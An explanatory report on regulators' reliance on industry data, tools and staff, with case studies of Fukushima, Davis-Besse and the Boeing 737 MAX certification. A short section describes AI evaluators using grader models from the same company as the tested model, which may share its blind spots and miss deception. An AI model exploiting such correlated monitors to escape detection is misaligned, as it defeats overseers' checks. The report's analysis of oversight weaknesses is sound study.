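# When regulators depend on the regulated industry's own tools and expertise

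## What regulators borrow from the industries they regulate

Regulators decide, for example, whether an aircraft may carry passengers or a drug may go on sale. To decide well, a regulator needs facts about the product and methods for judging those facts, and the firms it regulates often supply both. Information dependence is a regulator's reliance on an industry for the facts, methods or skills it needs to judge that industry. It is common in regulation and usually goes unnoticed.

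In 2011, people noticed that Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had relied on a power company's own calculation of tsunami risk. In December 2001, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had sent NISA a risk assessment for its Fukushima Dai-ichi plant that filled a single double-sized page. TEPCO had calculated that the water would rise no higher than 5.7 metres, well below the reactor buildings. According to CBS News' *Japan nuke plant's tsunami plan was 1 page long*, NISA apparently made no attempt to verify the calculation and asked for no supporting documents. "We did not look into the validity of the content," said Masaru Kobayashi, the head of its earthquake-safety section. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres over the site. The flood destroyed backup generators, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

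The IAEA (2011), the United Nations' nuclear agency, sent a mission to the plant that spring and confirmed that NISA had never reviewed the figure. The mission thought the figure alone should have caught the regulator's attention, since it was almost double the 3.1 metres in the plant's licence and was based on a nearby fault instead of a distant one in Chile. Japan was also a world leader in tsunami science and had people who could have checked TEPCO's page, but nobody asked them to.

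### Four kinds of borrowing

A regulator can borrow data that a firm has measured or recorded. Drug regulators, for instance, read the results of trials that the manufacturer ran.

A regulator can borrow models and tools. Some banks calculate their required capital with an internal model, a risk model that the bank builds and runs itself.

Regulators can borrow technical standards, the agreed methods for drawing conclusions from data. TEPCO followed tsunami guidelines from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and 22 of the 35 members of the committee behind them had strong ties to the nuclear industry, CBS News reported. The guidelines included a method for calculating the height of the water, but not its force or the impact of the debris it carries.

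A regulator can also borrow the industry's employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on delegation, a legal arrangement in which employees of the regulated firm carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. According to FAA testimony published by the US Department of Transportation, the practice dates back, in one form or another, to the 1920s.

Regulators often borrow several of these things at once, which limits what a check can catch. TEPCO's page combined the company's choice of past earthquakes, the company's computation and the engineers' method. Suppose NISA had run a confirmatory analysis, in which a regulator uses its own tool to recalculate something the firm has already calculated. With the same earthquakes and method, it would presumably also have arrived at something close to 5.7 metres. The analysis would have caught a slip in TEPCO's arithmetic, but the larger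 error was in the inputs. TEPCO had used only recent historical records, and several later studies found that a tsunami in the year 869 had run far inland near the site.

### Why regulators borrow

The most obvious reason regulators depend on firms is that firms already have the information. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists what a regulator has to find out before it can write a sensible rule: how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what could reduce it, and what each remedy would cost or disrupt. When Firestone tyres began to fail on American roads, the road-safety regulator had to work out how much each of four factors contributed: heat, underinflation, the tyres themselves and the vehicles. Firms are often the best source for such answers, which government is badly placed to collect, at least cheaply. But firms also have a strong incentive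 to share the favourable information and withhold the rest. Coglianese and colleagues therefore treat information gathering as a strategic game, and they argue that some closeness between a regulator and individual firms can serve the public if it gets the firms to share what they know.

A firm also usually learns of a new risk before its regulator does. The Hindu reported that four days before the Fukushima disaster, the plant's operator, TEPCO, gave the regulator, NISA, a briefing paper on studies that suggested a tsunami of up to 10 metres was possible. TEPCO planned to present a new assessment of the plant that October.

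*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, describes regulators who struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more. In a fast-moving field, the people who understand the newest technology are mostly the ones building it. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, a formal model of policy making, assumes the extreme case, in which an agency can learn about its field only by watching what the firm it regulates does.

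Finally, it is expensive for a regulator to repeat all of a firm's work. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, lawmakers pressed the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, on why aircraft makers help to certify their own planes. He answered that the agency would otherwise need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). The FAA was defending its own practice and had no reason to understate the figure, so it is best read as a rough upper estimate. Even a fraction of it would be a lot of money, and much of the repeated work would only confirm what the firm had already got right.

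### Independent judgment

If regulators can't avoid some borrowing, they need to be able to notice when the borrowed data or tools are wrong. Here, a regulator's judgment is independent if its conclusion would have been different had the industry's data or tools been wrong.

An honest regulator can approve dangerous equipment if she relies on the industry's instruments. Suppose an inspector must reject any boiler running above 100 units of pressure, and she reads the pressure from a gauge supplied by the boiler's maker. The gauge shows 98, so she passes the boiler. If the gauge reads ten units low, the true pressure is 108 and she should have rejected it. She took no bribe, read the gauge carefully, and rejected a boiler at 103 last week, but nothing in her procedure tells her whether the gauge is accurate. Using her own gauge would fix this, provided it did not have the same fault.

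The definition concerns how a regulator reaches a decision, not who signs it. The FAA stressed in its testimony that it makes "all key decisions" when it certifies an aircraft, but an agency can do that even if every decision rests on numbers it cannot check. Dependence is also a matter of degree. An inspector with her own crude gauge would catch an error of fifty units but miss an error of ten.

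A good safety record is weak evidence of a regulator's independence. As long as the industry's numbers are right, the regulator will approve the same products whether or not it checks them. Elwell told the lawmakers that the FAA's approach had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades". If that is true, it is good evidence that manufacturers were mostly right, but much weaker evidence of what the FAA would have done if they had been wrong.

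Independence does not guarantee a correct answer either. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and similar plants to look for cracked tubes by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC made its own risk estimate and settled on mid-February. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the NRC's estimate had understated the danger. Even the understated figure was above the level of risk the agency generally accepted. The NRC's on-site inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid but lacked the expertise to recognize what they could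 mean, and the agency had no clear procedure for acting on its estimate.

### Dependence, capture and corruption

When a regulator misses a large problem, critics often blame "capture". Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry against the public interest because of the industry's influence. Corruption is narrower and involves an official trading a decision for private gain. Capture can happen without corruption, for example when an agency fears a lawsuit or its staff have adopted the industry's outlook. Information dependence requires neither capture nor corruption. An inspector who has to borrow a company's gauge depends on the company even if nobody has influenced her.

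Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They propose that anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in a form others could refute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about. Showing that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough. In one of their examples, an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new railway regulator alone because it would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which writers have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only that Olney expected it.

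*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls this definition exceptionally demanding, and the book's editors concede that the intent requirement may cause them to miss real cases. The definition is still useful as a discipline. On the facts above, Fukushima does not meet it. The make-up of the engineers' committee shows that the industry had an opportunity to tilt the guidelines, but it is little evidence of whether anyone did. The society defended the guidelines as objective, and their chief architect, Nobuo Shuto, said of the underestimate, "The honest truth is: We just don't know." However, Business Standard, reporting on a later IAEA study, describes analyses from 2007 to 2009 that pointed to a wave of around 15 metres. Both TEPCO and the Japanese authorities then held off in favour of further research, a delay that is harder to attribute to a lack of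 information.

Von Knebel uses "information capture" to describe firms flooding a regulator with material or giving it only selected material. In the terms above, these firms are exploiting information dependence, and this becomes capture once policy shifts as a result. His brief also lists the 737 MAX, the credit rating agencies and drug-company fees as examples of capture, but without the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss would ask for.

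The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Bribery laws and limits on moving between agency and industry jobs do not help an honest inspector who has only the manufacturer's instruments to measure with. The limits on job moves could even make things worse if they deter specialists the agency needs.

### Using AI to check AI

The same dependence has appeared in the oversight of artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and only a few companies can afford to build one. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer, such as a government institute or a private group, that tests such a model, for instance for dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive its users. It need not have any legal power over the developer. Evaluators often rely on a grader model, an AI model that scores or reviews the behaviour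 of another AI model, mainly because there are too many test records for people to read. If a model attempts 500 tasks ten times each, it produces 5,000 records. At twenty minutes per record, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read them, which is most of a working year, and the developer may want to release the model within weeks. Some of the work is also too specialised for most human readers to judge.

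The best graders are themselves frontier models, so an evaluator may end up testing a company's model with a model from the same company. If the two learned from similar data by similar methods, they may share blind spots. This is a case of correlated error, the tendency of two checkers to be wrong on the same cases, which also occurs when an inspector's second gauge has the same fault as the first.

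AI regulators borrow expertise from industry as well as tools. Von Knebel writes that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the regulated companies, and he gives an example of how this can affect standards. The European Union's expert group on AI guidelines had 52 members, four of them ethicists. Proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were dropped from the text, and industry representatives welcomed the more positive result.

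### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether a regulator has independent judgment depends on what it would have done with bad data, which is hard to observe directly. Different kinds of evidence each give part of the answer.

Official inquiries examine single cases most closely, because investigators can often obtain internal documents and question the people involved. That is how it became known that nobody at NISA had checked TEPCO's page. But governments open inquiries where something has failed. NISA had also asked other plant operators for tsunami assessments, and we cannot tell from Fukushima how many of those were equally thin, or how many thin ones happened to be right. Inquiries are also limited by their remit. GAO examined the NRC's conduct at Davis-Besse but not FirstEnergy's, because other authorities were investigating the company. Investigators borrow expertise from industry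 too. In *Senate Hearing 116-353*, the chairman of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board stated that technical advisers from Boeing and General Electric had accompanied his investigators to the 737 MAX crash sites. International rules allow this, since the manufacturer knows the aircraft best.

Statistical studies compare many cases, including ones where nothing went wrong, so they can show whether a pattern is common, but they are less good at explaining it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a study by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that American safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and industries in the South more, and concluded that larger rivals were using the rules to hurt their competitors. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a well-meant rule with high fixed costs, which always burden small firms more. Almost any regulation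 leaves some firms better off than others, so a researcher who looks for firms that benefited will almost always find some.

An experiment can isolate the effect of one factor by changing it and holding the rest steady, ideally through random assignment. If researchers randomly select which factories choose their own auditor, a later difference between the two groups' audit reports is probably due to who chose the auditor. Researchers can also plant an error and see whether the checker's verdict changes, which is the closest anyone comes to testing independent judgment directly. Agencies seldom let researchers randomise how they write or enforce rules, so such experiments are rare in regulation, and a result from one industry may not hold in another. Experiments are far easier to run on AI models, because a researcher can show a grader model the same planted error thousands of times.

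## When theory says reliance on an interested expert should work

Economists and legal scholars have tried to work out when a regulator can safely rely on a firm that has a stake in the answer. They disagree about what usually goes wrong. The industry might buy off the regulator, persuade her to take its side, overwhelm her with documents, or withhold some of what it knows. Better tools of her own would solve only some of these problems.

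### Theories of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. An industry may want the state to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Voters rarely resist, because each of them loses too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now hard to find a discussion of capture that doesn't mention the article.

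Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from American railroads by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He found that states had looser weight limits where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks were less of a threat) and where roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He was less successful at predicting when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and pharmacists, and he admitted that those results were not robust.

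In Stigler's theory, the regulator has enough information. A commissioner who favours the railroads does so knowingly, so a better measuring tool wouldn't change her decisions. Stigler thought the only way to get a different commission was to change the political support behind it.

Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees. Under what they call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler worried mainly about firms using rules to shut out competitors. Corrosive capture can look just like information dependence from the outside, which is one reason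 to require proof of intent.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes a subtler kind of influence. He argues that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one experiment he cites, officer trainees in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. He also describes a 2010 visit by staff of a new consumer-protection bureau to a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for a bank regulator.

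Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. The experiments are good evidence that group membership affects trust, but they don't show that it changed any particular banking rule. If he is right, though, giving an inspector a second gauge may not be enough, because she also has to be suspicious enough to use it.

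Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, examines the effects of the volume of information sent to regulators. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets almost no limit on how much anyone may send. Well-funded firms can submit so much technical material that public-interest groups can no longer afford to follow the argument, and drop out. The agency then loses the groups that would have tested the industry's facts, and any threat of a lawsuit comes mostly from industry. Drawing mainly on pollution rules, Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody intends it. The unintended version would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, but it is a clear case of information dependence. Among other remedies, she proposes that courts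 defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part in making the rule.

### What an interested expert will reveal

Suppose the regulator is honest, attentive and not overworked, and lacks only the facts. The firm knows them and can make any claim without expense or penalty, and she can't check what it tells her. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the expert will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the reports become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

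A numerical example shows why the expert stays vague. Suppose a hazard can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants a level of protection equal to the hazard, and the firm, which has to pay for it, wants 10 points less. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wants.

Suppose a firm wants protection set 10 points below its hazard, on a scale of 0 to 100. If the regulator took the firm's figure at face value, the firm would report 10 points too low. The regulator would expect this and add 10, so the firm would take off 20, and so on until exact figures meant nothing. A rougher report can still be informative. Suppose the firm says only whether the hazard is above or below 70, and the regulator sets protection at the middle of that range, which is 85 or 35. A firm whose hazard is exactly 70 wants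 protection of 60, which is 25 points from either option, so it gains nothing by lying. Firms with smaller hazards prefer 35 and firms with larger ones prefer 85, so they all report truthfully.

The same reasoning gives the most detail that the regulator can hope for at other levels of disagreement:

| Protection the firm wants, compared with the regulator | Largest number of ranges it can credibly report | Regulator's typical error (root mean square) |
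|---|---|---|
| 2 points less | 5 | 8 points |
| 10 points less | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 or more points less | 1, which conveys nothing | 29 points |

Even a 2-point disagreement leaves the regulator with a typical error of 8 points. She also learns much less from a report of low hazard than from one of very high hazard. In the 2-point case, the lowest range runs from 0 to 36 and the highest only from 96 to 100. This matters because she is likely to base approvals on low reports.

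The regulator in the theory knows exactly how far the firm's interests differ from hers and corrects for the difference, so she gets less detailed information but is not systematically misled. A regulator who trusts the firm more, as NISA did with TEPCO's tsunami figure, can be systematically misled.

Reliance is more likely to work when a firm can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second line of theory to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Firms with the best test results will publish them. Silence then suggests something worse than the best, so firms with the next-best results publish too, and eventually only those with the worst results have any reason to keep quiet. This works only if the regulator knows that the firm has the results and treats silence as bad news. NISA asked for no supporting documents, so TEPCO's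 silence didn't count against it.

*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) presents a model in which an agency's policy preferences can help it get better information from an outside party than its political leaders could. A regulator's leanings may therefore affect the quality of the evidence she receives as well as how she reads it.

### Making a false report costly

A regulator can also punish false reports. Suppose a firm gains g by understating a risk, the regulator catches it with probability p, and it then pays a penalty F. On average, understating the risk costs the firm p × F, so a firm that cares only about money will report truthfully only if

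pF ≥ g.

If a firm gains 10 by understating its risk and the penalty is 40, the regulator must catch at least a quarter of false reports to deter them. Suppose she checks reports with the firm's own model, which may repeat the understatement, and so catches only a tenth of them. A firm that understates its risk then gains 10 and expects to pay 4. The penalty would have to rise to 100 to deter it.

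That may not be possible, because a court might refuse to impose such a penalty or the firm might go bankrupt before paying it. If the regulator can collect at most 50, she has to find another way to check that raises p back to 0.2. Assuming a constant p also favors her, because a firm that knows which model she will use can put the understatement where that model won't detect it.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) adds a second channel to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which misreporting carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks, the results approach those of pure cheap talk, where misreporting carries none. Powers that a regulator rarely uses therefore have little effect. Kwak notes that the US securities regulator gained new oversight powers in exchange for letting large investment banks calculate their capital with internal models, but then hardly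 used those powers.

The calculation covers only deliberate understatement, and TEPCO may well have believed its figure. A penalty can't deter an error the firm doesn't know it is making, though it might make the firm look harder for errors. To catch honest errors, the regulator has to hope that a second checker would notice what the first one missed.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose a firm and a regulator each examine a product, and each misses a fault with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability q². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

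q² + r·q(1 − q).

If the second checker copies the first in a share r of cases and works independently in the rest, both miss the fault with probability rq + (1 − r)q², which is the same expression rearranged.

Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in ten. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. If their misses are uncorrelated, the second checker catches 90 of those, and 1 per cent of all faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the second checker catches only 45, and 5.5 per cent get past both.

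A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. Paired with the same first checker, an independent checker who misses 40 per cent of faults lets 4 per cent through, compared with 5.5 per cent for a correlated checker who misses 10 per cent. This is the argument for giving an inspector a crude gauge of her own. But if she misses more than 55 per cent of faults with it, the regulator would do better to borrow the more accurate gauge.

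Regulators rarely know r, and it probably varies with the kind of fault. If NISA had simply repeated TEPCO's calculation, r would have been low for arithmetic errors and close to 1 for errors in the choice of earthquakes. For AI models, researchers can estimate r by counting how often two models fail on the same questions.

### The case for involving the industry

So far, this report has described industry involvement mainly as a source of error, but it also gives regulators knowledge. A regulator that keeps firms at a distance can be independent but lack that knowledge, like the inspectors who saw the acid deposits at Davis-Besse.

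Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, argue that most studies of capture misunderstand expertise by treating it as neutral knowledge, formed outside politics, that a regulator could in principle get elsewhere. In their view, expertise takes shape within the political process and carries the values of the people involved. Their example is the standards for protecting the American power grid from cyberattack. If the knowledge needed to protect a grid does not yet exist, an agency can't hire an independent expert who has it, so it has to develop that knowledge with the people who run the grid.

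This is a good argument against assuming that every close relationship is capture. It is a weaker defence of any particular standard, because an agency and an industry can come to share a mistake.

In the same industry, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees grid reliability through a form of self-regulation. According to Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, NERC once justified this by saying that utilities had the expertise, accountability was clear, and public and private interests were aligned. They accept that the arrangement was good enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the system. But they argue that these conditions no longer hold, because climate change calls for expertise that NERC lacks, competition has blurred who is responsible for a failure, and NERC's structure favours incumbents.

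In the calculations above, expertise lowers q, clear accountability raises p, and aligned interests make reports more precise, but none of them lowers r. Well-meaning engineers who learned the same methods can still overlook the same fault, so even a very good partnership needs someone who uses different methods.

### What AI policy experts reported

How well these theories describe AI policy depends partly on what companies do, much of which happens in private. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) therefore interviewed people who were in a position to see it. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, research and civil society. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

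The experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the management of information in 9. Status, one of Kwak's three mechanisms, came up in 7, as did influence through the media. Only one expert mentioned the flooding that worries Wagner. Experts who complained about information usually said that companies withheld it. One example was that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

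Most of the experts who discussed outcomes feared weak rules or none, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition. A former congressional staffer said that when you depend on a company's expertise in a negotiation, the company prefers to argue over technical details, and if you argue about its statistics on its terms, "it feels like you're just losing."

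Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Capture would have been hard for them to show, because Carpenter and Moss's test begins with a definition of the public interest, and the interviewees together named 14 different goals for regulation.

These counts reflect the opinions of a small, non-random sample. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which probably brought to mind some that the expert would not have raised unprompted. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that informed people considered it important in early 2024, but not that it changed 15 decisions or works better than lobbying. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, but they set out to study harmful influence, so the interviews don't measure how often a company's knowledge improved a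 rule.

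## What inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX found about delegated certification

When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it missed a danger because Boeing withheld information, Boeing's own employees did the checking, and FAA staff knew too little to ask the right questions. One of the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

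The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its tone is accusatory, so its conclusions call for more caution than the emails and internal documents it quotes.

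### From individual designees to a company unit

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work. The FAA used to rely on individuals it appointed itself, called designated engineering representatives. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes a company, and a unit inside the company makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had long experience with delegation, so it could choose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. It also paid and supervised these members, who were called "authorized representatives" during the MAX project.

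Boeing managers and advisers now stood between these representatives and the FAA's engineers. This was partly intentional, because the agency's specialists had been getting too many inquiries. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded in October 2019 that the extra layers kept representatives from freely raising their concerns with the agency.

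The panel counted 45 FAA employees in the office that oversaw Boeing, compared with about 1,500 authorized representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, counted 42 employees and 23 engineers. By either count, there were more than 60 representatives for every FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

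The FAA had meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety, which might have allowed a small office to cope. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The international panel found that the safety documents for MCAS were among the items the FAA first kept and then delegated.

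The high share of delegated work was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The panel found it more notable that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept many of the project's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that it met the rules. The panel did not see this practice widely elsewhere.

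The FAA had received warnings about its oversight. In 2015 the inspector general found that it often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors but missed more serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's certification, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They argued that a company under financial pressure would not always make the right finding about its own product.

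### How MCAS got through

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to lower the nose without any command from the pilots.

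In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. If the FAA had a one-in-four chance of discovering that Boeing had understated how new MCAS was, the penalty would have had to be $800 million to offset the smaller sum.

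The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design anyway.

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds to a malfunction such as MCAS activating by mistake. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to this malfunction in a simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. One pilot's session is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

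In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees per activation. Within hours of the decision, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

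The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required more analysis. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, later accepted that MCAS should have been classed as a safety-critical system.

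In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. His colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted his concerns. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could end up fighting the system.

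A separate software fault disabled a cockpit alert on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. The alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing noticed this in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020.

The table shows when information reached the FAA. It draws on the House committee's findings, except for what the FAA's flight-test staff knew, which the inspector general established in June 2020.

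| What Boeing knew | Since when | When the FAA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Its test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react | November 2012 | No record that Boeing told the FAA; public by October 2019 |
| MCAS could move the stabilizer much further | March 2016 | Flight-test staff knew before certification; certification engineers and training officials did not |
| A representative was worried about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | June 2016 | The representative did not tell the FAA |
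| Nobody had repeated the failure analysis after the redesign | 2016 | December 2018 |
| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | August 2017 | After the first crash |

### Where an independent check would have helped

Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance. If the FAA had checked Boeing's analysis using the same reaction time, it would probably have missed the problem.

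A better check would have been to put several ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, feed MCAS a false sensor reading without warning them, and time their responses. The best time was soon after the March 2016 redesign, when MCAS had become more powerful and Boeing still had a year before certification. Slow reactions would have undermined the "major" rating. A higher rating would have made it much harder to defend relying on a single sensor or to keep MCAS out of the manual.

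The test would have required someone at the FAA to know that MCAS had changed and understand why that mattered, but nothing like the 10,000 extra employees that Elwell said the agency would need to do all the certification work itself. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system did not. The House committee blamed both poor communication between FAA offices and Boeing's silence.

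### Delegation, concealment or weak expertise

Concealment explains much of why the FAA certified the aircraft, because the agency could not weigh a test result it had never seen. But some of what looks like concealment may have been confusion within Boeing. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign but told House staff in 2020 that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. He had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, but if he was telling the truth, these facts had not reached the person at Boeing who most needed them.

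Delegation made it easy for such information not to reach the FAA. At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second result, and none reported it to the agency. Boeing maintained that it had no duty to share the documents containing the result, and the House committee accepted that in some cases the representatives had broken no rule by staying silent.

The representatives had the expertise that delegation is supposed to provide. They asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016, before the crashes. They raised these concerns with colleagues who worked for the same company and had to meet the same schedule. Under the older system, a designee might have mentioned them to a regular contact at the FAA.

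A delegation system depends on representatives speaking up, and Boeing's own survey suggests why some might hesitate. In November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, recorded how people felt, so it doesn't show how many findings the pressure changed.

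The inspector general's February 2021 report, a less partisan source, supports this explanation. He found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

Withheld information explains less about the second crash. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. It also admitted that it had not used simulators before certification to test combinations of failures that could set off MCAS. A draft FAA report in February 2019 found no breach of the agency's rules in either omission.

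In December 2018, the FAA also estimated that without a fix to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

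The decision was less reckless than the total of fifteen crashes suggests. Spread over, say, 30 years, that would be one every two years, or about a one-in-five chance of a crash in any five months. The fleet was still small in early 2019, so the estimate implied a much lower risk while Boeing prepared its fix. But a MAX had already crashed 17 months after the model entered service, which should have made the FAA doubt any calculation suggesting that it had plenty of time. The agency also still did not know about the 10-second test, so Boeing's silence may have affected this decision too.

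As with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the regulator had produced an alarming estimate itself but did not act on it decisively. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff a year later that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. More staff or better tools would not have helped much if their results never reached the people making the decision.

Before the first crash, the biggest problem was probably that Boeing withheld information, which delegation made easier. Before the second, the bigger problem was the FAA's own judgment. The FAA's weak expertise contributed to both, and delegation may have caused some of that weakness. The international panel thought the FAA's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved in it.

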